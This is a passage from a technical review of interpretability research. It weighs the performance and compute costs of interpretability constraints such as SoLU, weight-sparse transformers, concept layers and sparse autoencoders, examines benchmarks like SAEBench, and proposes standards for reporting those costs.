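| Concept layer in pretraining | 10^19 to 3 × 10^20 operations | Nats | Overhead shrinks; loss gap appears to shrink | Strong for the overhead, weak for the loss |
| Sparse autoencoder splices | 70 million to 9 billion parameters | Nats | No steady trend | Weak: one autoencoder per model |

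Researchers can be confident only that the concept layer's overhead shrinks as models grow, because this follows from counting operations. No study has shown that interpretability constraints worsen the scaling exponent, but few could have detected a slight worsening.

In the Pythia models, the trend again depends on the unit. The loss added by splicing in an autoencoder falls from 0.176 nats at 70 million parameters to 0.108 at 1.4 billion. But if the loss floor for the test text is the Chinchilla value of 1.69 nats, the reducible loss falls proportionally faster, from 2.85 nats to 1.50, so the added loss rises from about 6% of the reducible loss to 7%.

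For weight sparsity, Barez and colleagues suggest that increasing model size along with sparsity may produce models that are both capable and interpretable. The experiments show that larger models have a better trade-off between loss and circuit size, but they don't show whether the 100- to 1,000-fold compute penalty shrinks with model size.

### What blocks comparison across model families

Combining results from several families would give a wider range of sizes, but families differ in more than size. Their tokenizers split text differently, and the loss is an average per token. Suppose one model splits a 1,000-byte passage into 250 tokens and averages a loss of 2.5 nats per token, while another splits it into 200 tokens and averages 3 nats. The second model has the higher loss per token but predicts the passage better, because its total loss is 600 nats rather than 625. A gap of 0.1 nats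 per token would also mean 25 nats over the passage for the first model and 20 for the second. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes corrects for this difference in tokenization.

Differences in training data are harder to correct for. Code is more predictable than ordinary prose, so a model trained on code has a different loss floor and scaling curve. The weight-sparse transformers were trained on Python code and most of the other language models on general text, so each gap has to be measured against a baseline curve fitted to the same kind of data.

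For sparse autoencoders, results also depend on which activations researchers choose. OpenAI trained its GPT-4 autoencoder on activations from five-sixths of the way through the model, while Delisle and Tan used the middle layer to compare splice costs. Even at the same layer, leaving out the first token of each text can greatly change the measurements for one family and barely affect another. In Llama-3.1-8B, it reduced the share of variance along a single direction from 97% to 3%. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the share was still 99.7% without that token.

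Training settings can create a false trend even within a family. SoLU and the sparsely gated linear neurons used a learning rate and other settings chosen on unconstrained models. If those settings suit constrained models less well as size increases, the constraint will appear to worsen the scaling exponent. Training length also matters. CRATE's loss was still falling after 160 billion tokens, when GPT-2's had nearly levelled off, so a longer run might have narrowed the gap. Researchers can also bias the comparison towards their new design by tuning it more carefully than the baseline.

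The safest way to compare families is to measure the performance gap against a matched baseline within each family, then convert it to an equivalent amount of compute using that family's own scaling curve.

### Whether larger vision models are easier to understand

A constraint could reduce performance by the same amount at every scale and still be less worthwhile for larger models if it makes them less understandable than smaller ones. The best evidence from human studies on model size and understanding comes from unconstrained vision models. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) compared nine of them, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million parameters to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million. The training sets ranged from about 1 million to 400 million images.

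The researchers tested 84 randomly chosen units per model, where a unit is either a single neuron or a channel of neurons that detect the same pattern. Thirty people judged each unit. Each participant saw nine images that activated the unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. Guessing would give 50% correct.

Participants answered correctly about 80% of the time for all nine models when the examples were photographs. None of the models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. Synthetic images, generated to activate a unit as strongly as possible, helped less, and participants tended to score lower with them on the more accurate classifiers.

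The 80% figure overstates how understandable the units were, because the new images were the ones that activated each unit most and least. In a follow-up with two models, Zimmermann and colleagues used slightly less extreme images, and accuracy dropped sharply. With synthetic examples, it fell almost to chance.

The study had enough units to detect a difference of about 10 percentage points between models, so it could have missed a smaller effect. It also covered only a 13-fold range of sizes, and the models differed in architecture as well as size.

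Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a problem with the test. They replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the activation range, which reveal almost nothing about what a unit responds to. Participants should have done no better than chance, but they scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32. They could apparently work out the answer by elimination, more easily for ResNet-50. In the original study, ResNet-50 had scored 83% and ViT-B/32 had scored 80%. Measured against these baselines, ViT-B/32 did better, with a gain of about 27 points compared with 23 for ResNet-50.

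Colin and colleagues then ran a new study without this shortcut. They used sparse autoencoders to extract features from six vision transformers, and 377 participants either clicked where a feature should appear in a new image or described the feature in words. On the clicking task, where chance is 50, the larger of two ordinary supervised models scored 86 and the smaller scored 80.3. Four foundation models, each about the size of the larger supervised model but trained on broader data, scored between 71 and 79.7. Greater size therefore didn't reduce interpretability in the one pair that isolates it, but the newer training methods appear to have reduced it.

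The researchers also report that interpretability was unrelated to performance on other tasks. This is weak evidence, because with only six models a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. One measure of interpretability had a correlation of −0.77 with image segmentation performance, which would be a strong trade-off if it held across more models.

### What the language-model studies found

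For language models, the main evidence from human judges is the SoLU experiment, where the gain in interpretable neurons fell from about 25 percentage points to 9 in the largest model. Most other studies use language models as judges. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of each neuron in GPT-2, and a simulator model used it to predict the neuron's activations. The explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. According to *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), scores fell steeply as the model being explained got larger.

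Scoring single neurons may account for part of the decline. In one layer, the average neuron scored 0.147, but directions that combined several neurons, chosen to be easy to explain, averaged 0.718. The model therefore had features that GPT-4 could describe, but they weren't aligned with single neurons. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, also reports that training models with different activation functions improved the scores, which suggests that design can offset some of the decline.

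Bai and Ma used a similar method to compare CRATE with GPT-2. These are their scores on a mixture of strongly activating and random passages:

| Layers | CRATE | GPT-2 | CRATE's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 | 8.8 | −4.9 |
| 2 | 8.1 | 4.2 | +3.9 |
| 3 | 9.1 | 3.6 | +5.5 |
| 6 | 8.0 | 5.4 | +2.6 |
| 12 | 6.8 | 6.3 | +0.5 |

CRATE's advantage shrinks in models with more than three layers and almost disappears at twelve, although the paper describes the improvement as holding across a wide range of sizes. The advantage also shrinks on the other two tests, from 7.1 to 2.5 and from 2.0 to 0.2. Five small models can't establish a trend, but the pattern resembles SoLU's.

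Results for sparse autoencoder features are more encouraging but less consistent. Delisle and Tan had one language model describe each feature and another use the description to predict where it would fire. For randomly chosen features, the AUC of these predictions rose from 0.72 in Pythia-160M to 0.77 in Pythia-1.4B and 0.81 in Pythia-6.9B, and swapping the two language models' roles gave a similar rise. In Gemma 2, the 2B and 9B models scored about the same. For the Pythia features whose removal did the most damage, scores stayed between 0.55 and 0.57, barely above chance. The loss added by splicing in the autoencoder more than doubled from Pythia-1.4B to Pythia-6.9B, so the larger model's features were easier to describe but left out more of what the model used.

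Automated scores need controls. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) found that larger judges gave higher scores even to the same explanations, so a comparison across model sizes has to use the same judge throughout. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) reports a more basic flaw in stored test results, mostly for GPT-2 features. A simple rule that exploited the structure of the test items beat the displayed score in 735 of 1,001 runs and fell below it in 89.

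In their work on weight-sparse transformers, Gao and colleagues warn that circuits for complex behaviour in more capable models would be extremely large, and that some behaviour may have no simple description. They propose building a series of interpretable models up to the capability of GPT-3, which would test the compute penalty and circuit size over a much wider range.

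## How the cost should be reported

A study can make the performance loss from an interpretability constraint look small even when all its numbers are correct. With one sparse autoencoder (SAE) in place, GPT-4 keeps 98.2% of its performance by one measure, but by another it performs like a model trained with 10% of its compute. Under a reporting standard, every study would report the same figures, each chosen to prevent a particular misreading.

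### A fair comparison

The baseline should have the same data, budget and tuning effort as the constrained model. Suppose repeated runs of a model vary with a standard deviation of 0.01 nats. A researcher who tries ten learning rates for the constrained model and keeps the best result would gain about 0.015 nats by luck, even if the learning rate made no difference. Elhage and colleagues trained their SoLU models with settings chosen for the baseline, which favours the baseline instead. Reporting how many settings were tried for each model shows which one the comparison favours.

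A study should also test several strengths of the constraint and plot performance against interpretability. Elhage and colleagues point out that improving interpretability is trivial if performance doesn't matter, since one could replace the network with a linear regression. Testing only one strength doesn't show whether a weaker constraint would have kept most of the benefit, and it makes methods hard to compare. If one method adds 0.02 nats of loss and gives circuits of 100 edges, and another adds 0.05 nats and gives circuits of 30, neither is clearly better until someone measures both at the same loss or the same circuit size.

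Researchers need several model sizes to show a trend, and repeated runs with different random seeds to show how much of it could be noise. Intervals calculated from a fitted curve can't fully replace the repeated runs. Madsen and colleagues calculated theirs by reshuffling the distances between their data points and the fitted parabolas. A parabola has three adjustable numbers, so it passes close to any four points. The distances are therefore typically only half as large as the real noise, and the interval is too narrow unless the researchers correct for this.

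The study should give the gap in nats, the compute-equivalent, and the fitted curve that connects them, so that others can redo the conversion if a better estimate of the loss floor appears. It should also describe the test text, because a model's loss usually depends on how much context it has. Gao and colleagues, for example, used passages of only 64 tokens in all their SAE experiments.

### Costs that the loss leaves out

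A report should give separate figures for training compute, inference compute, memory and running time because they affect different people. Guide Labs pretrained Steerling-8B on 320 GPUs for about 21 days, or 161,000 GPU-hours, but that total doesn't show how much the concept layer added. The model also traces its answers to similar training passages, using a searchable index that takes up 808 gigabytes even after compression. Neither the loss nor the operation count for training reflects that storage.

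Labelling and analysis take human or machine time. Gao and colleagues spent about one researcher-day on each of the three weight-sparse circuits they interpreted by hand, all chosen because they looked simple. Naming the 16 million features in the GPT-4 dictionary at one minute each would take about 267,000 hours, or more than 130 working years. A language model could name them instead, but that would add to the compute.

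Average scores can hide large differences between tasks. Madsen and colleagues compared several mixtures of data for the second phase of training Steerling-8B. A mathematics-heavy mixture averaged 0.379 over seven benchmarks, against 0.376 for one with added code. But the mixture with code did better on five of the seven and tied on another. The mathematics-heavy mixture averaged higher only because it scored 0.441 on one set of mathematics problems, where the mixture with code scored 0.328. An average over the same tasks could also hide damage from an interpretability constraint.

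### How much of the model the explanation covers

A study should state what share of the model its explanations cover and whether that share is of all weights, only the nonzero ones, or something else. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim describe the zeros in a weight-sparse transformer as trivially interpretable. Suppose that one weight in a hundred is nonzero, and that 15% of the nonzero weights have a reliable description. If the zeros count as explained, the explanations cover 99.15% of all weights, even though 85% of the weights that affect the model's computation remain unexplained.

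The study also needs to test whether information bypasses the interpretable part, for example by deleting or scrambling everything outside that part and measuring how far performance falls. A score that the design guarantees can't replace this test. When Madsen and colleagues removed the residual from their concept layer, the concept contribution rose to 1 because no other route remained, which did not mean that the concepts were any clearer.

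### Why interpretability scores need the same care

A score can improve without any improvement in understanding. Gao and colleagues describe an SAE feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An earlier scoring method gave a high score to the explanation that the feature fires on every use of "stop". That explanation has high recall, because it includes all the cases where the feature fires, but low precision, because it also includes many where the feature doesn't. A method that mainly rewards recall becomes more misleading as dictionaries grow and features become more specific.

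Human ratings depend on who gives them. In the SoLU experiment, all three raters judged about 60% of SoLU neurons interpretable, but one rater judged about 20% of baseline neurons interpretable and the other two judged about 40%. The estimated gain was therefore about 40 percentage points for the first rater and 20 for the others. Elhage and colleagues thought the first rater was stricter and less willing to ignore weak activations.

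The stage of training at which a model is measured can also affect the result. Madsen and colleagues measured the correlation between known and unknown concepts before and after the last phase of training, in which the learning rate falls to zero and the layer starts to use only its strongest concepts. The correlation measure fell by a factor of 3 to 10, while the match between concepts and their names barely changed. Comparing one model before this phase with another after it would therefore show a large difference in correlation unrelated to their designs.

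### What SAEBench found

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, tested whether SAEs that reconstruct activations better are also more useful. They trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B or Pythia-160M. The dictionaries had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 features, with roughly 20 to 1,000 active at once. The researchers used eight measures. Two were loss recovered and automated interpretability, which scores written descriptions of features. The other six test how well the features isolate particular concepts:

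- Sparse probing measures how accurately one or a few features identify a known concept, such as sentiment.
- Feature absorption looks for gaps in a feature. For example, a feature for words starting with S might miss 5% of them because other features have taken them over.
- RAVEL tests whether an edit can change one fact and leave related ones alone, such as moving Paris to Japan while its people still speak French.
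- Unlearning tests whether suppressing some features removes knowledge of one subject without harming others.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that confuses two properties, such as profession and gender, and tests whether deleting the features for one of them corrects it.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) deletes the features for one category and tests whether classifiers for other categories still work.

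Better reconstruction did not reliably mean better results on the other measures. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and specific features at several nested levels, recovered less of the loss than two simpler designs but did best on five of the eight measures, particularly with 40 to 200 active features. Larger dictionaries improved loss recovered and automated interpretability in every design, but they also made feature absorption worse and usually lowered SCR scores, which a researcher who looked only at the first two measures would have missed.

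On several of the tasks, methods that don't use SAEs did better than any SAE. So the best SAE in the benchmark may not be the best tool for a practical job, and a study should compare SAEs with the strongest alternative as well as with each other.

Karvonen and colleagues recommend testing each design with 20 to 200 active features, because many scores depend heavily on that number. They found 50 to 150 a reasonable compromise, but no single setting was best for everything. They also chose not to combine the measures into one score, because the weights would be arbitrary and users' needs differ.

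SAEBench reports performance and interpretability together, but it measures performance by loss recovered, which has the flaw that made the GPT-4 result look so good. It also applies only to SAEs, so it can't compare them with weight-sparse transformers or concept layers. The chess test that Yang and colleagues used for mixtures of experts comes closer to a joint benchmark because it gives a loss and two interpretability scores for several kinds of model, but chess positions are a narrow test for a language model.

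### How reliable the benchmark is

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked six of the evaluations in the SAEBench software, including a newer version of sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of five. Chanin, who was also one of SAEBench's authors, first scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds. The differences between these scores show how far apart the scores of two SAEs must be before one run of each can separate them:

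| Measure | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets, five features | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing, 5 datasets, one feature | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 features deleted | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 features deleted | 0.094 | 0.083 |

For TPP in the last row, one SAE would have to score almost twice the average before a single comparison could reliably show that it was better.

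SCR and TPP had a more serious problem. With 500 features deleted, the SAEs' scores on both measures fell during training, as if training made them worse. On artificial activations with known features, SCR was negatively correlated with true quality when many features were deleted. Chanin recommends dropping both measures, which are two of the five on which Matryoshka SAEs did best. Matryoshka SAEs still lead on the other three, which supports the conclusion that reconstruction is a poor guide to the other measures.

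Chanin also trained four similar Matryoshka SAEs three times each. Only seven of 34 scores reliably separated the four versions, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several others, a different version scored best in each of the three repeats. The most repeatable scores are therefore mostly those that Karvonen and colleagues found insufficient, while many of the scores closer to practical use are too noisy to rank similar designs. Researchers need repeated runs to measure interpretability as much as they do to measure loss.

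### Four studies against the standard

The table applies the standard to four studies. "Missing" marks items that a study left out.

| Item | SoLU | Weight-sparse transformers | Guide Labs models | GPT-4 SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline and tuning | Matched at every size; settings chosen for the baseline | Dense models with equal loss | Small runs at one learning rate; missing at 8B | GPT-4 without the SAE |
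| Performance against interpretability | Missing: one main design per size | Loss against circuit size | Missing: one main design in the scaling runs | Reconstruction error against active features |
| Sizes | 10 million to 50 billion parameters | 0.9 to 14.8 million nonzero weights | Up to 3 × 10^20 operations, then one 8B model | GPT-4 and smaller relatives |
| Repeats and intervals | Missing | No interval with the 16-fold reduction in circuit size | 90% intervals on fitted curves | No interval with the 10% figure |
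| Loss and compute | About 0.01 nats; size multiplier, but compute-equivalent missing | 100 to 1,000 times the compute | Fitted curves; gap missing in both units | 10% of training compute |
| Running the model | Training under 1% slower; inference and memory missing | 100 to 1,000 times the compute | Layer is 4% of parameters at 8B | SAE needed only for analysis |
| Labelling and analysis | 660 neurons at one or two minutes each | About a day for each circuit studied by hand | 11 billion passages; missing from the compute formula | 16 million features to name |
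| Results by task | Seven sets of tasks | Circuits for 20 tasks | Seven benchmarks; matched baseline missing | 61 tasks for testing features |
| Share covered | 42% to 60% of sampled MLP neurons | Circuits for 20 simple tasks | 88% of logit contributions; named share missing | One layer |
| Test for bypassing | Informal, on one neuron | Deleted the circuit, and everything else | Deleted the residual | Replaced the whole activation at that layer |

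Guide Labs could fill one gap in its reporting without new training by publishing the difference in loss at the two compute budgets its small models share. Training the missing 8B baseline would take about as much compute as pretraining Steerling-8B itself. Training a matched pair at 1 or 2 billion parameters would take less compute and would still test whether the trend continues.

The SoLU study has the strongest performance comparison of the four, but the weight-sparse study tests its explanations more directly.

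### How large a cost is acceptable

Elhage and colleagues argued in 2022 that developers are unlikely to adopt an interpretability method widely if it significantly hurts performance. They noted that the largest language models were estimated to cost millions of dollars to train, so a company using such a method would have to spend millions more to get an equally good model. They called this "a tough sell" even if the gain in interpretability were dramatic, but accepted that a minor loss of performance could be worth a major gain.

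Gao and colleagues accept a far larger compute overhead for research. They describe weight-sparse models as extremely inefficient and unlikely ever to reach frontier capabilities, but believe that training larger ones would be scientifically valuable. A large multiplier on a small model can add relatively little compute. If a dense model takes 10^19 operations to train, a sparse equivalent that needs 100 times the compute takes 10^21, or about 2,400 GPU-hours at the speed of Guide Labs' pretraining run. Adding 5% to a training run of 10^25 operations takes 500 times as much compute as training that sparse model.

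These positions are compatible if one concerns products and the other research. The harder disagreement is over whether small models can teach researchers enough about large ones. Elhage and colleagues saw most of SoLU's benefit disappear in their largest model, and they cite this as a reason to test ideas on frontier models. On the other side, a weight-sparse circuit for nested lists predicted mistakes that dense models of similar ability also made. This is evidence that findings can carry over from sparse to dense models, but it doesn't show that they carry over from small models to large ones.

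In high-stakes decisions, the extra errors can matter more than the extra compute. Rudin argues for interpretable models in such settings, but mainly on the grounds that they are often just as accurate, so the argument doesn't justify a large loss of accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga would rather have a partial explanation from an accurate model than a strict bottleneck that is often wrong. Kenny and Shah accept some loss of accuracy as necessary to meet regulations. Their insurance model was 7.9 percentage points less accurate than the original, or about 79 more wrong answers per 1,000 accident reports. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether a person reviews each decision and whether the insurer could legally use the more accurate model.
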